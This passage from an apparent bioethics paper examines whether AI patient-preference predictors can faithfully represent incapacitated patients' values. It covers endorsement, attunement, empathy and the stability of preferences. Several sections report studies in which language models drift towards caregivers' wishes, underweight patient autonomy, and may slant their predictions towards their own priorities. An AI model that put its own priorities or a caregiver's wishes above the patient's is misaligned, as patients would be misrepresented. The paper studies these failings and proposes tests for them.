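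According to Earp and colleagues, some critics of the predictors similarly object that a machine cannot appreciate the reasons and values behind a patient's preferences. The reply in the original P4 paper is that this holds software to a higher standard than people. If a surrogate correctly reports what a patient said she wanted last week, without knowing why she wanted it, few would complain that the surrogate had failed to respect her autonomy. In their 2026 paper, Earp and colleagues add that it helps to know that Grandpa wants no treatment in a coma with less than a 25% chance of full recovery, even if nobody understands his thinking.

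That is right as long as Grandpa's situation matches his statement. In a new situation a tool does need the patient's reasons, as it would for Alice, who wanted chemotherapy so she could be at her granddaughter's birth. But it needs them as information about the patient, and doesn't have to find them convincing.

### A surrogate who rejects the patient's faith

Surrogates sometimes act on values they reject, which challenges the claim that only someone who endorses a value can treat it as a reason. Jehovah's Witnesses, for example, believe the Bible forbids them to take in blood, and they refuse transfusions of red cells and plasma even when they may die. Suppose Miriam, an invented patient, is a Witness who is unconscious and bleeding after a car crash. Nobody can find a written refusal. Her surrogate is her brother Tom, an atheist who thinks the doctrine rests on a misreading that kills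 people. He would accept blood himself, but he tells the surgeons that Miriam would refuse it and that they must not transfuse her.

A value can guide someone who does not share it. Tom thinks Miriam's faith is false, but he still treats it as a very weighty reason. She would refuse because God forbids it, whereas he refuses because the decision is hers and she believes that God forbids it.

A sceptic can reply that Tom does endorse his sister's right to live by her own convictions, and that otherwise her faith would be only a fact about her to him. The sceptic could then revise the second premise to say that only someone who endorses *some* value that gives the patient's values weight can treat them as reasons. The revised premise is consistent with Tom's case, but adopting it concedes the main point, that a surrogate can follow a faith without holding it. It also leaves open what else could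 give the patient's values weight, as respect does for Tom. For many nurses it is professional duty, and for some of them perhaps only the wish to keep their jobs.

Tom's respect adds nothing to his knowledge of Miriam, but it makes him more dependable. A surrogate acting only for appearances might give way if the surgeons pressed him, or if he realised that he could save Miriam's life by lying about her beliefs. Software is dependable in the same way if it keeps giving the patient's values the same weight when someone pushes against them. The models in the study by Mishra and colleagues did badly on a related test, often drifting towards whatever a caregiver wanted. Developers could test for this dependability without first deciding whether a model endorses anything.

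The rule "no blood" does not settle every case, which answers another objection the sceptic might raise, that Tom is only applying this rule and needs no insight into Miriam's values. Suppose the surgeons offer albumin, a protein extracted from donated plasma. Witnesses leave such products to individual conscience, so Tom has to work out where Miriam would have drawn the line. He remembers that she once accepted an injection of antibodies made from plasma, and that she explained at the time why it did not trouble her. He concludes that she would probably accept the albumin.

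Philosophers disagree about how well an outsider can do this. John McDowell argued in "Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following" (1981) that the things a community admires or condemns may have nothing in common that an outsider could pick out, so an outsider must at least try to make sense of the community's outlook to apply its concepts to new cases. Bernard Williams replied in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985) that an insightful observer can learn to predict how people will use such concepts without sharing their values, as anthropologists do. Tom, who has argued with Miriam about religion for twenty years, is such an observer. McDowell's point explains why a list of forbidden products would be a poor substitute for Tom, but it does not show that he needs to convert.

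Doctors sometimes defer in a similar way. *Defending deference* (2023) argues that both autonomy and beneficence support deferring to the attitudes to risk that patients endorse on reflection. A cautious doctor may therefore help a bold patient have a risky operation without becoming less cautious about her own health.

Surrogates can endorse values, but that does not ensure they will follow the patient's. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 experienced surrogates, of whom 21 supported the idea of using a patient preference predictor. The other five said they would not use one because they had based their decisions on the patient's best interests rather than on substituted judgement. A main theme of the interviews was that surrogates, rather than the patient's preferences, should determine how decisions are made.

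The remaining premise, that an AI endorses nothing, is hard to assess because it depends on what endorsing involves. If it requires emotion, as on Scheffler's account of valuing, the premise may well be true. If stable priorities that guide choices are enough, some current models may come close. The argument fails either way, because Tom can follow Miriam's faith without endorsing it. If models do have priorities of their own, the worry becomes that they might follow those when they should follow Miriam's.

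### Preferences the patient did not endorse

The patient's own endorsement matters more than the surrogate's or the tool's. People have preferences that they regret, and a faithful surrogate needs to know which ones. In *Clarifying substituted judgement*, Phillips and Wendler (2014) argue that surrogates should choose the option that best promotes the life the patient valued, including the influence the patient wanted to have on other people, even if the patient would have chosen differently. On this "endorsed life" approach, asking what the patient would have chosen is a useful rule of thumb because people mostly choose in line with their values, but it fails when they make choices that they themselves regard as mistakes.

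Phillips and Wendler's main example is an unconscious patient who needs antibiotics through a drip. While she had capacity she avoided needles, so she would probably have refused. If she avoided them because her religion treats invasive procedures as a violation of something sacred, her surrogate has a strong moral reason to refuse the drip. But if she avoided them out of a fear that she regretted, considered baseless and never managed to overcome, they argue that her past refusals give the surrogate no reason to withhold the antibiotics.

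While she had capacity, doctors would have had to accept her refusal in either case. Phillips and Wendler explain this by distinguishing respect for a person's liberty from respect for her plans and values. Respecting liberty means not interfering with her choices, however unwise. If she is unconscious and left no instructions, she is making no choices for others to interfere with, but they can still help her life go as she wanted.

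The endorsed life approach also differs from the philosopher Daniel Brudney's proposal that surrogates continue the life the patient actually led. Phillips and Wendler describe a man who loved his family but became angry under the stress of medical decisions and ignored their interests. Each time, he regretted it and apologised. A surrogate who continued his pattern would ignore the family again, while one who followed the endorsed life approach would give more weight to the apologies.

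The usual standard arguably handles the phobia, but only when panic is severe enough to remove capacity. In that case, the surrogate asks what the patient would have decided with capacity. The English Court of Appeal reasoned this way in *Re MB* (1997), about a woman who had agreed to a caesarean but could not face the needle. Phillips and Wendler also describe a patient who often misjudged probabilities, or who tended to pick whichever option someone had framed as avoiding harm. Such people normally have capacity, so the usual standard, read literally, would have the surrogate repeat their errors.

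A model trained on the choices of the woman who was afraid of needles would predict that she would refuse the drip. The prediction would count as correct if researchers compared it with what she would have said, even though it reproduced a fear she wanted to be rid of. Under this approach, a better model would need evidence of what she thought about her refusals, such as a message saying she was ashamed of having walked out of the clinic again. Researchers would also need to ask participants which of their own answers they would want others to follow.

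Phillips and Wendler expect that a patient's values will often fit several options equally well, so that the surrogate has no single correct choice to find. This is another reason, besides incommensurable values, why a predictor should not always name a single treatment.

The approach risks letting others dismiss preferences they find unreasonable. The patient in the example regarded her own fear as baseless, but Ruth never said anything like that about her dread of machines. If a doctor or a model inferred that she would have disowned the dread because it seems irrational, they could easily end up promoting the life they valued instead of the one she did. Funer and Hempeler stress that even a prediction drawn from extensive personal data is an inference, and differs in kind from a preference that the patient formed, reflected on and authorised for later use. A prediction that Ruth would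 have rejected one of her own preferences is also an inference, so it should require clear evidence from her.

### Evidence the patient would not accept as a reason

Critics have also asked that patients endorse the evidence behind a prediction. In an example from the philosopher Stephen John, Jane is elderly and an observant Catholic. Her age and religion may both help to predict what treatment she would want, but she regards only her religion as a reason for choosing one. As Earp and colleagues describe John's view, decisions made for Jane should draw only on reasons, values and evidence that she took into account, or would have. They attribute a milder condition to O'Neil, that Jane would regard the information as appropriately related to how her preferences formed, or at least would not reject it as inappropriate.

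Defenders of the PPP answer that it uses Jane's age as evidence of what she wants, since people her age more often want less treatment, and not as a reason to give her less. They suggest imagining a game show in which your spouse wins you a million dollars by correctly guessing all your treatment preferences. They expect most people would want the spouse to use any fact that helped, including facts they would never treat as reasons themselves. In their view, the surrogate's reasoning, unlike a breathing tube, is not something that happens to the patient, so it is not part of her life in the relevant sense.

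The defenders test this on a harder case, an unconscious woman who was not proud of her birthplace and did not want anyone to consider it in decisions about her. A predictor has a 75% chance of matching her preference if it uses her birthplace and a 55% chance if it doesn't. The defenders accept that her surrogate faces a dilemma, but they think her autonomy only supports using the more accurate predictor, because autonomy concerns how her life goes. They see her wish about the birthplace as a separate wish about procedure, which the surrogate has to weigh against her autonomy.

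The distinction between evidence and reasons is sound, and it answers the objection that a PPP misdescribes why people choose what they do. The game show analogy is less convincing, because the host can check the spouse's answers. In a hospital nobody can check the prediction, so its basis is one of the few signs of whether to trust it for this patient. A birthplace, like any group statistic, is therefore a weaker basis than reasons the patient gave herself. But this argument is about reliability, so it would not rule out using the birthplace if nothing better were available.

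Earp and colleagues think that a P4 satisfies O'Neil's condition better than a PPP does, because it relies on information specific to the individual. But not all such information would satisfy the condition. For example, a language model might have learned to associate short, misspelt messages with a dislike of doctors, and apply that association to a woman who types badly. Her spelling is specific to her, but she would be very surprised to learn that it had been used to predict her preferences.

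### Priorities that models already have

Bioethicists worried about values hidden in medical software before language models became common. McDougall (2019), in *Computer knows best?*, discussed Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments. Ranking treatments by expected survival, for instance, presupposes that a longer life matters most. McDougall warned that if such value judgements were fixed and covert, medicine could return to paternalism. She called for "value-flexible" AI that would respond to each patient's values and treatment goals.

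Someone could in principle read a ranking program's value judgement from its formula, but researchers have to infer a language model's priorities from its recommendations. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) did this for 12 models using 50 clinical dilemmas. Each dilemma offered two medically reasonable recommendations that favoured different values. One dilemma was whether to discharge a psychiatric patient or hold them in hospital against their will.

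The researchers used four standard principles of medical ethics: autonomy (respecting the patient's wishes), beneficence (acting in the patient's interest), nonmaleficence (avoiding foreseeable harm) and justice (balancing individual and public goods fairly). For each principle, they scored a recommendation +1 if it promoted the principle, −1 if it violated it and 0 if it was neutral. Doctors reviewed 110 candidate dilemmas and rejected 60. Each model answered every remaining dilemma ten times in the role of an experienced doctor, with a setting that allows its answers to vary. For comparison, 25 doctors in the United States answered each dilemma once.

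To estimate priorities, Chandak and colleagues used the same logistic formula as a choice model. They subtracted the second option's score on each principle from the first's, multiplied each difference by a weight, and searched for the weights that best explained the choices. In the psychiatric case, detention promotes beneficence and nonmaleficence (+1 each) but violates autonomy and justice (−1 each). If discharge does the reverse, the differences are +2, +2, −2 and −2. With invented weights of 1 for autonomy and 0.5 for each of the others, the sum is 1 + 1 − 2 − 1 = −1, which gives a 27% probability of recommending detention. If the weight on autonomy falls to 0.1, the sum is 0.8 and the probability rises to 69%.

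In 82% of the dilemmas, the typical model gave the same recommendation at least nine times out of ten. The doctors disagreed with each other much more, and in 24 of the 50 dilemmas neither option got more than 70% of their votes. Models were no less consistent on the dilemmas that divided the doctors. A patient who asks one model again will therefore probably hear the same view, whereas a second doctor might well disagree with the first. Because each doctor answered only once, these results don't show that models are more consistent than individual doctors.

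Eight of the 12 models had priorities within the range found among the doctors. The other four, GPT 5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Sonar Pro, gave little weight to autonomy. When the researchers converted the weights to percentages totaling 100%, autonomy received between 6.1% and 12.8% from these models and 43.7% from the doctors as a group. The case descriptions state what the patient or surrogate wants, so a model that recommended something else had been given this information and probably gave it little weight, much as Bensinger's genie might.

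These shares are rough. When other doctors labelled the dilemmas again, any two of them agreed on only 59% of the labels. The new labels changed the highest-ranked principle for six of the 12 models, though they changed the order of the models by distance from the doctors much less. The doctors were volunteers, mostly from academic hospitals. Newer versions of several of the models have since appeared, and a low weight on autonomy in one version may not carry over to the next.

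It is less clear whether such priorities amount to values. In three of the models, rewording the sentences that carried the values changed the recommendation less than 9% of the time, against 3% when the researchers repeated the question unchanged. Reversing the values in those sentences changed it 23% of the time. The models were therefore responding to more than the wording, but they hardly tracked the values closely, even allowing that not every reversal should change a decision. Chandak and colleagues cite other research in which models' choices did not match their stated values. They also leave open whether models represent the four principles internally in a way that influences their recommendations.

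They also describe the evidence on steering as discouraging so far. In the research they cite, training gives models a baseline that is difficult to override, and models fall well short of the ideal when asked to adopt a contrasting perspective. A tool for Ruth would have to set its own priorities aside and reason from hers.

### How a model's priorities could distort its account of Ruth

The dilemmas tested what models would recommend, not how accurately they describe a patient's values. A model could rank autonomy last and still report Ruth's wishes correctly, just as Tom reports Miriam's. Human surrogates often find it difficult to separate a patient's wishes from their own. In a 2001 study, Angela Fagerlin and colleagues found that surrogates' predictions about life-sustaining treatment resembled the surrogates' own wishes more closely than the patients'.

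A model could make the same mistake in several ways. It might interpret an ambiguous remark to support the treatment it would recommend, reading "no machines" as a remark about lasting dependence if it favours prolonging life, or as a literal refusal if it favours comfort. It might also select passages from Ruth's letters that fit its recommendation. In the study of dilemmas, the models' written explanations usually mentioned values on both sides, but may have devoted more space to the side the models chose. If instructed to follow the life Ruth endorsed, a model could also classify the preferences it disagreed with as fears she would have disowned.

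These distortions would matter most when the evidence is weak. Suppose Ruth's letters are three times as probable if she would accept the ventilator as they are if she would refuse it. Two models assess the letters equally well but start from different odds, one at 2 to 1 in favour of acceptance and the other at 4 to 1 against.

| Strength of the evidence for acceptance | Model that starts at 2 to 1 for | Model that starts at 4 to 1 against |
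|---|---|---|
| 3 to 1 | 86% | 43% |
| 50 to 1 | 99% | 93% |

When the evidence is weak, the choice of model determines whether Ruth seems likely to accept a ventilator, but both models lead to the same conclusion when it is strong. A starting assumption is legitimate if it reflects how often patients in Ruth's position accept a ventilator, but it distorts the estimate if it reflects the model's bias towards survival over comfort. Readers can't tell from the final percentage which of these the assumption reflects.

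Researchers could test for this distortion by giving several models the same files from people who still have capacity. Each model would recommend a choice and, in a separate session, predict what the person would choose. The participants' own answers would show where the predictions were wrong. If one model's errors lean towards its own recommendations, and the errors of a model with different priorities lean the other way, the models' priorities are affecting their predictions. A hospital that knew the direction of a model's bias could warn Ruth's daughter about it, or show her predictions from two models with opposite biases.

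## Whether attunement requires feeling and acquaintance

Even if the prediction were unbiased, Ruth's daughter would hear it during a conversation, and somebody would have to understand her reply. Suppose the daughter says, "She would hate this," while a doctor is asking her about the ventilator and a nurse is tying padded mittens onto Ruth's hands because Ruth is confused and keeps pulling off her oxygen mask.

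The daughter was looking at the mittens when she spoke, but in a written record her remark would look like an answer to the doctor, and so a refusal of the ventilator. If she meant the mittens, the nurse could leave them off and ask her to sit and hold her mother's hand. If she meant the way everyone was talking across the bed, the doctor could start speaking to Ruth as well. She may also have been describing her own distress more than her mother's.

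Attunement is a reliable readiness to notice what matters to a person in a situation and to respond fittingly. A system could describe Ruth's values correctly and still lack attunement if it applied them to the ventilator when the trouble was the mittens. *Relationally competent attitudes and actions*, a review of research on general practice, describes how attuned doctors pick up clues to what a patient thinks and feels, check their reading with the patient, and respond to what they hear. According to the review, a reply that is adequate in theory may still be wrong for this patient in this consultation, so doctors can hardly rehearse their replies.

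Any chatbot can ask "What would she hate?", but it first has to notice that the remark is unclear. Some critics think noticing this requires feeling, and others think it requires years of knowing the patient.

### Attunement as a learned sensitivity

The philosopher Peter Railton thinks that people learn attunement from experience and that their emotions carry much of what they have learned. In *The affective dog and its rational tale*, Railton (2014) draws on neuroscience suggesting that the affective system, which produces emotions and quick likes and dislikes, learns flexibly. It builds up a sense of how good or bad various possibilities are and revises it with experience. He therefore opposes the view that gut reactions are fixed alarms.

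Railton tests the idea on a familiar thought experiment in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial* (2020). A runaway trolley will kill five workers unless someone pushes a large man off a footbridge into its path. About 75% of Railton's students say that nobody should push him, and some psychologists attribute this to a crude aversion to using physical force. In Railton's version without the force, someone beckons from a distance, and the man steps onto the track and dies. Between 60% and 70% of students still object. In another version, someone waves the five workers off the track, and a bystander who sees the same signal steps onto it and dies. Between 70% and 90% of students approve of waving in this case.

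Most students also said they would trust a roommate less for pushing or beckoning, while waving typically made no difference. Railton hypothesizes that their quick reactions draw on learned models of people and partly reflect a judgment about what sort of person would do such a thing. He says these classroom polls are only suggestive. If he is right, a feeling can contain information that a person cannot put into words, as a nurse's sudden unease might when the daughter speaks.

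Railton describes affect as bringing together many kinds of information and then redirecting attention, memory, inference and motivation all at once. A nurse who hears the strain in the daughter's voice stops tying, follows her gaze and remembers that Ruth was calmer before the mittens went on. On this account, the listener at the bedside needs that redirection. Humans achieve it through emotion, and Railton suggests that designers of AI systems might copy what emotion does.

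His case that artificial systems could learn such responsiveness runs roughly as follows:

1. Children become sensitive to harm, fairness and intention with little explicit teaching. By nine months they can infer people's goals from behaviour, and by three or four they will resist an adult's rule that they consider harmful or unfair.
2. They get there largely by learning to predict the people around them. Accurate prediction pushes them to represent what others want and believe, even when it differs from what they want and believe themselves.
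3. This learning uses general methods. Language software has already picked up much of the structure of grammar and meaning from text, without programmers supplying the rules.
4. Similar methods might therefore let an artificial system learn which features of a situation matter ethically.

Such a system does not need to share anyone's emotions. Railton compares it to a program translating the French line "Où sont les neiges d'antan?" The program could choose "Where are the snows of yesteryear?" over the clumsy "snows of previous years" without feeling nostalgia. Likewise, he argues, a system could simulate another person's point of view without "reliving the experience". It would have to model people's inner states well from their behaviour and give their goals weight for their own sake when comparing possible actions.

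A swindler can meet the first condition while failing the second. Language models have made the first look achievable, but recent models tend to give way to a caregiver's wishes, which casts doubt on the second. There is also a gap between steps 2 and 3. Railton's infants are curious, extend and withdraw trust, and find out at once when they have misjudged somebody, whereas a model that learns from text mostly reads about other people's misjudgements. Railton says he has no expertise in how artificial ethical learning should proceed, and his argument shows that it is possible in principle, not that any existing system has managed it.

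### Feeling as a guide to what matters

Medical training long taught doctors to set their emotions aside. In 1906 the physician William Osler held that doctors had to neutralise their feelings in order to "see into" their patients, according to *Empathy Is a Protective Factor of Burnout in Physicians*. Jodi Halpern, a psychiatrist and bioethicist (not the Halpern who studied pre-marked directives), argued the opposite in *From Detached Concern to Empathy* (2001). In her account, resonating with a patient's changes of feeling helps a clinician recognise what is significant to that patient. It also guides the clinician in imagining how the situation feels to the patient, which may differ from how the clinician would feel in it.

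Someone can know that Ruth's daughter is upset without knowing what the moment is like for her. A listener of the kind Jodi Halpern describes would feel a change in mood when the daughter looked down at the mittens, and would want to know why. Halpern later called this attitude "engaged curiosity", which *Empathy in patient care* explains as an emotionally engaged interest in learning more about the patient's point of view.

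The curiosity matters because resonance can also mislead. A doctor who shares the daughter's horror of life support may take "this" to mean the ventilator because of that horror. Asking a question would correct the mistake, but feeling the horror more strongly would make it more likely. Jodi Halpern's listener is therefore reliable partly because of a readiness to check, which a listener could have without the resonance. Resonance may still be what prompts most people to check.

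Some researchers define clinical empathy so that it barely involves feeling. *Digital clinical empathy in a live chat* quotes a definition of empathy as mainly understanding the patient's suffering and being able to communicate that understanding. *Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings*, a review protocol, points out that people who deny AI empathy because it cannot feel are applying a stricter standard than health care usually does. That is a fair point about consistency, but changing the definition does not show whether a clinician without feeling would have noticed the mittens.

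### Perception and rules

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made the best-known argument that computers cannot notice what matters, beginning with *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). Skilled people, he held, do not assemble a situation out of neutral facts and then apply rules to it. They see it from the start as calling for some response, because they have bodies, needs and long practice. A program that worked by rules would need further rules to tell it which facts were relevant, and then more rules for applying those. Critics of medical AI have carried the argument into the consulting room:

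1. Guidelines describe typical patients, so good care means adapting them to the individual.
2. To adapt them, a doctor has to perceive which details of this patient's history and examination matter.
3. That perception is a bodily skill, which nobody can reduce to rules.
4. Computers can only follow rules.
5. So computers cannot adapt care to the individual.

Premise 4 accurately describes the programs Dreyfus first attacked, whose makers wrote down what counted as relevant. It is misleading about neural networks, which learn from examples to respond to combinations of features that nobody listed. Neural networks do run on exact mathematical operations, but as far as anyone knows, brain cells also behave in regular ways, and Dreyfus did not conclude that brains cannot perceive. He later doubted that neural networks would generalise as people do unless they had something like human needs and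 a human body.

The argument therefore depends mostly on premise 3. If that premise is true, a system without a body will misjudge relevance in ways that skilled people do not, and researchers can test that. The people such a system would be compared with also vary in skill. *Exploring the Ethical Challenges of Conversational AI in Mental Health Care*, a review of 101 articles, reports the worry that AI lacks the "touch" with which professionals detect something hard to pinpoint in a patient. It also reports, from the same source, that not all professionals are good at this. Given only the transcript, both a program and an experienced nurse would probably miss the mittens.

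### Obstacles to empathic AI

Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather (2021), in *In principle obstacles for empathic AI*, develop Jodi Halpern's account into an argument that better engineering could not help. They accept that AI may become good at cognitive empathy, which means recognising what someone feels. They deny that it can have the empathy patients need, and their main steps are these:

1. Empathy is attention to one particular person, guided by emotional resonance with that person.
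2. People do not reach it by inference. Nobody concludes that she is sad from observing that her head is hanging, as the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein pointed out, so nobody understands another person's sadness by matching his posture to her own.
3. AI can only apply general representations and rules to data about a patient, or infer her feelings from outward signs.
4. So AI cannot empathise.
5. An imitation that gave equivalent results, which they call "empathy*", would not do either. The system would have no intention to help that could direct its attention, so it would be right only by accident.

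Step 2 is plausible about people but gives little reason to deny that machines can be attuned. It rules out understanding others by analogy with one's own case, but a language model doesn't need that analogy, because it can learn how distress shows itself from what a great many people have said and done. Wittgenstein's observation does not settle whether that amounts to resonance.

Montemayor and colleagues also weaken step 1 themselves. Replying to the objection that they merely assume machines have no inner life, they say that only the person receiving empathy needs qualitative states, meaning states that feel like something to have. The giver must be an emotional being who attentively follows the other person's shifts of feeling, and they note that some philosophers take emotions to be a kind of judgement. If so, the question is whether a system can keep its attention on the patient and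 give weight to what she needs, rather than whether it feels emotion. This is close to Railton's pair of conditions. Montemayor and colleagues reply that the motivation has to be social and emotional in a way that even a conscious machine made of chips would lack, but they give less argument for that restriction than for the rest.

Nozick's conditions for tracking also apply to whether a response succeeds by accident. If a system suggests removing the mittens when the daughter looks at them, and would have talked about the ventilator if she had been looking at the doctor's leaflet, its success is no accident, whatever its motive. A kind nurse who removes the mittens because she always does so when relatives visit is right by luck.

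The argument is stronger on the benefits patients get from feeling that someone cares, which is what its evidence concerns. Montemayor and colleagues cite research finding that patients tell more to doctors who seem attuned to them. A patient may say anxiously that a headache "just kept coming back", and reveal the rest only after sensing that the doctor has noticed the worry. Patients follow only about half of medical recommendations. Those who trust their doctor are more likely to follow them, and that trust depends partly on seeing that the doctor is worried too. People with cancer also coped better with the diagnosis if they felt that their doctor had empathised.

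These are reasons against replacing the person at the bedside, but not against giving that person a tool that identifies what Ruth probably valued. Montemayor and colleagues allow that prediction may be just what AI can contribute. *Why care resists coding*, a more recent sceptical article, similarly directs its ethical claims mainly at AI that takes over contact with patients, and accepts that AI supporting an accountable clinician may be compatible with ordinary care. *What Is Required for Empathic AI?* (2024) also holds that what is required depends on how the AI is used, and counts therapy and long-term treatment among the settings where the patient has to feel truly cared for. Ruth's daughter may need to feel that from whoever sits with her, but she does not need it from the software that searched the letters.

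Montemayor and colleagues also worry that a machine with only cognitive empathy would resemble a psychopath, who reads people well and manipulates them without remorse. Railton complicates the comparison by citing research that psychopaths also tend to have serious deficits in attention and in foreseeing bad outcomes, even for themselves. In humans, then, a lack of concern for others may come with a poorer grasp of situations. Developers can't assume the same is true of software, so they have to test its concern for others and its grasp of situations separately.

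### What shared history adds

Starke and Jox hold that applying a patient's own reasoning takes "rich relational and narrative experience" of the person. Earp and colleagues respond to other critics, who say that relatives' intimate knowledge sometimes gives them better insight than software could have. These claims could mean that a shared life supplies evidence found nowhere else, or that knowing a person is itself a relationship, so no amount of information would be enough.

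Surrogates predict patients' choices poorly, which challenges the claim that knowing a patient personally provides better evidence of their values. Earp and colleagues argue that relatives would do better if years together regularly revealed how someone reasons. They add that relatives also rely on memories, and that a personalized patient preference predictor (P4) could draw on more material than any one person can retain, including messages from recent weeks when the family was out of touch. Fagerlin's study of surrogates suggests that shared history also doesn't keep relatives' own wishes out of their predictions.

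The accuracy studies may also have missed what acquaintance is good for, because they tested whether relatives could predict patients' answers about imagined treatments. They did not test whether a daughter can tell her mother's frightened silence from her angry one, or knows that her mother could never bear to have her hands held down. A relative could be excellent at this and average at predicting answers on a form. Such knowledge would make the daughter a valuable witness when the nurse reached for the mittens, even if a model better predicted Ruth's answer about the ventilator.

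In one sense of "know", knowing a person is a relationship, and Ruth's daughter knows her mother in a way that no archive does. But a nurse who met Ruth yesterday can notice that the mittens distress her and take them off. If that response is fitting, attunement does not require years of acquaintance, although acquaintance often makes it easier. Besides evidence, the relationship gives the daughter standing to speak for Ruth and to answer for what she says on Ruth's behalf. A tool would not gain that standing by becoming more accurate.

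### Tone and gesture

*Machine Learning Algorithms in the Personalized Modeling of Incapacitated Patients' Decision Making* (Rzepiński, Deskur-Śmielecka and Chojnicki, 2024) raises a more practical objection to the P4. People convey their preferences partly through gestures and facial expressions, which a model trained on written words can't access. If Ruth wrote "wonderful" in a message about a hospital visit, it might be praise or sarcasm, and anyone who had heard her say it would know which.

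The objection succeeds against a text-only P4. Earp and colleagues accept the point and reply that leading models now process sound and video as well as text, so developers could include recordings in the training material. That answers the technical part of the objection but not the practical part, since most people leave few recordings of the moments that would matter. Ruth's family might have hours of video of choir concerts but none from the evening she came home from her throat operation.

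A camera at the bedside would help in a different way, by showing what the daughter was looking at. Her gaze and the timing of her remark are the best evidence of what she meant by "this", and a model that received them could use them. But this would require recording a family in distress, which many families would refuse.

Gestures narrow down what someone is referring to better than they reveal what someone values. When Ruth pulls at her mask, for example, she may not be refusing it, since the strap may hurt. *Reconstruction of patients' treatment preferences in disorders of consciousness*, a systematic review, found that relatives and professionals infer preferences from such behaviour. In one study it describes, most surrogates of patients with severely impaired consciousness took such behaviour as a sign of a will to live. They may have been right, but a reflex can look the same, and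 people who hope for recovery are more likely to see a will to live. A model trained on families' interpretations of these movements would learn that bias as well as their insight.

### Ratings of warmth

Recent studies have found that people often rate AI replies as more empathic than those of clinicians. *In praise of empathic AI* describes a study in which health professionals compared replies from ChatGPT and verified doctors to medical questions on Reddit's r/AskDocs, and judged ChatGPT to have the better bedside manner. The people who had asked the questions did not rate the replies. In a study reported in EMARKETER's *Patients prefer AI-generated electronic health record messages*, 30 people were more satisfied with a language model's replies to patients than with clinicians' replies. They were also less satisfied with shorter messages from clinicians, so some of the model's advantage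 may have come from having unlimited time to write.

Ratings like these measure how a reply sounds to the person judging it, but attunement depends on whether the reply fits what was going on. A reply can sound warm without fitting. Suppose a chatbot answers the daughter, "I can hear how much you love your mother, and how painful it is to imagine her on a ventilator." Most judges would call that warm. But if she meant the mittens, the reply misunderstands her, and it may also push her towards refusing a treatment she had not been talking about. A tired nurse who says only "Shall I take those off?" would probably score lower for warmth, even though the nurse understood her.

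The judges also see only one message and one reply, so they cannot tell whether the reply would have changed in a different situation. A model could earn high marks by giving everyone the same few sympathetic sentences. The ratings can still be useful, for example if patients disclose more when they sense empathy. However, *Considering the Role of Human Empathy in AI-Driven Therapy* suggests that listeners will probably not experience a machine's expressions of shared feeling as they would a person's. The University of Leicester's *AI is beating doctors at empathy* calls for researchers to measure missed diagnoses, inappropriate advice and patients' outcomes, as well as whether a reply sounds empathic.

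Researchers could test attunement by filming actors in the bedside scene several times with the same words, changing only where the daughter looks and when she speaks, so that "this" refers to the ventilator in one version and the mittens in another. They would then ask nurses, strangers and AI models what they would do next, giving some the video and others only a transcript. If models with the video responded to the right thing as often as nurses did, it would be hard to maintain that noticing requires feeling. If models and nurses both did much worse than people watching their own relatives in similar scenes, that would support the claim that attunement requires acquaintance.

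At a real bedside, the listener can also ask the daughter what "this" referred to, and she can say that she meant the mittens. But she can't settle whether Ruth would hate them, or would mind them less than going without oxygen. She is the best available source on that question, but she could be wrong.

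## Values that change, and what the patient's confirmation can settle

Ruth's daughter could be wrong about the mittens because her mother has changed. Ruth formed her views on machines while she was well, and illness may have altered them. She may never have had a view on some questions, such as whether padded hands are worse than too little oxygen. A system can track her values only if she has some that bear on the decision and they last from when she wrote her letters until someone has to act on them.

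### How stable treatment preferences are

*Stability of End-of-Life Preferences* (Auriemma, Nadiger and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 59 studies that followed people's preferences for end-of-life care over time. In 17 of the 24 studies with usable figures, more than 70% of preferences stayed the same. Preferences changed less among hospital inpatients and seriously ill outpatients than among older adults without serious illness, and refusals of treatment were more stable than requests for it.

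A later review, *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025), is less reassuring. It covered 25 newer studies with 5,711 patients, and in ten of the studies at least half the patients changed their goals or preferences.

The two reviews conflict less than they seem to, because Murali and colleagues counted anyone who changed even once. If each patient has a 10% chance of changing her answer between one interview and the next, 10% will have changed at least once after two interviews, and 47% after seven, the largest number of interviews in any of the studies. In the 15 studies of good quality, each extra interview was associated with about 7 percentage points more patients changing, while longer follow-up made no clear difference. That looks more like fluctuation than steady drift, though 15 studies are too few to be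 sure.

Smaller studies also found both stability and change. In *The stability of treatment preferences among patients*, 104 people with advanced cancer chose between prolonging life and comfort. After a month, 81% gave the same answer. During follow-up of up to three months, 32% changed their answer at least once, in no consistent direction. A Spanish study, *Stability over time in the preferences of older persons for life-sustaining treatment*, found that 86% kept the same preferences, but that the death of a relative or an increase in illness could change people's views.

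Murali and colleagues found no difference in how often broad goals and specific treatment preferences changed, though values might be expected to last longer if they lie behind preferences. But *The stability of care preferences following acute illness*, which followed frail older people for 24 weeks, found that some goals were more stable than others. Ratings of independence and comfort each stayed stable for 86% of participants, while ratings of extending life stayed stable for only 61%. The steadier ratings would not help a doctor much, because a patient can keep rating comfort as important while changing her mind about a ventilator.

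A patient's preferences can also change while their values stay the same. Murali and colleagues link the changes to patients' health, mood and understanding of their prognosis. When Alice learns that chemotherapy cannot keep her alive until her grandchild's birth, a model that stored only her preference is out of date, but a model that stored her reason and received the new prognosis is still current. Counts of changed answers therefore overstate how often people's values change, though nobody has measured by how much.

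### Adaptation and transformative experience

Some illnesses change people more deeply, or at least turn out differently than they expected. Jason Riis and colleagues (2005) had 49 dialysis patients and 49 healthy people record their moods repeatedly over a week. The two groups reported similar moods, although the healthy people expected life on dialysis to be much worse. Marie-Aurélie Bruno and colleagues (2011) surveyed people with chronic locked-in syndrome, who are conscious but almost completely paralysed. Of the 65 who rated their well-being, 47 described themselves as happy. Only about half of those invited replied, and the unhappiest may have been among those who didn't.

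Such findings have two possible explanations. Healthy people may forecast badly, in which case better information would correct their preferences without changing their values. Or disability may change what people value, so that someone who once cared most about her work comes to care more about conversation. Happiness surveys do not show which explanation is right.

The philosopher L. A. Paul, in *Transformative Experience* (2014), argues that the second kind of change undermines ordinary decision-making. She calls an experience epistemically transformative if it teaches people something they could not have learned without having it, as tasting an unfamiliar fruit does. It is personally transformative if it changes what they care about most. Becoming a parent may do both. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

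1. To choose rationally in the usual way, people compare how valuable each possible future would be to them.
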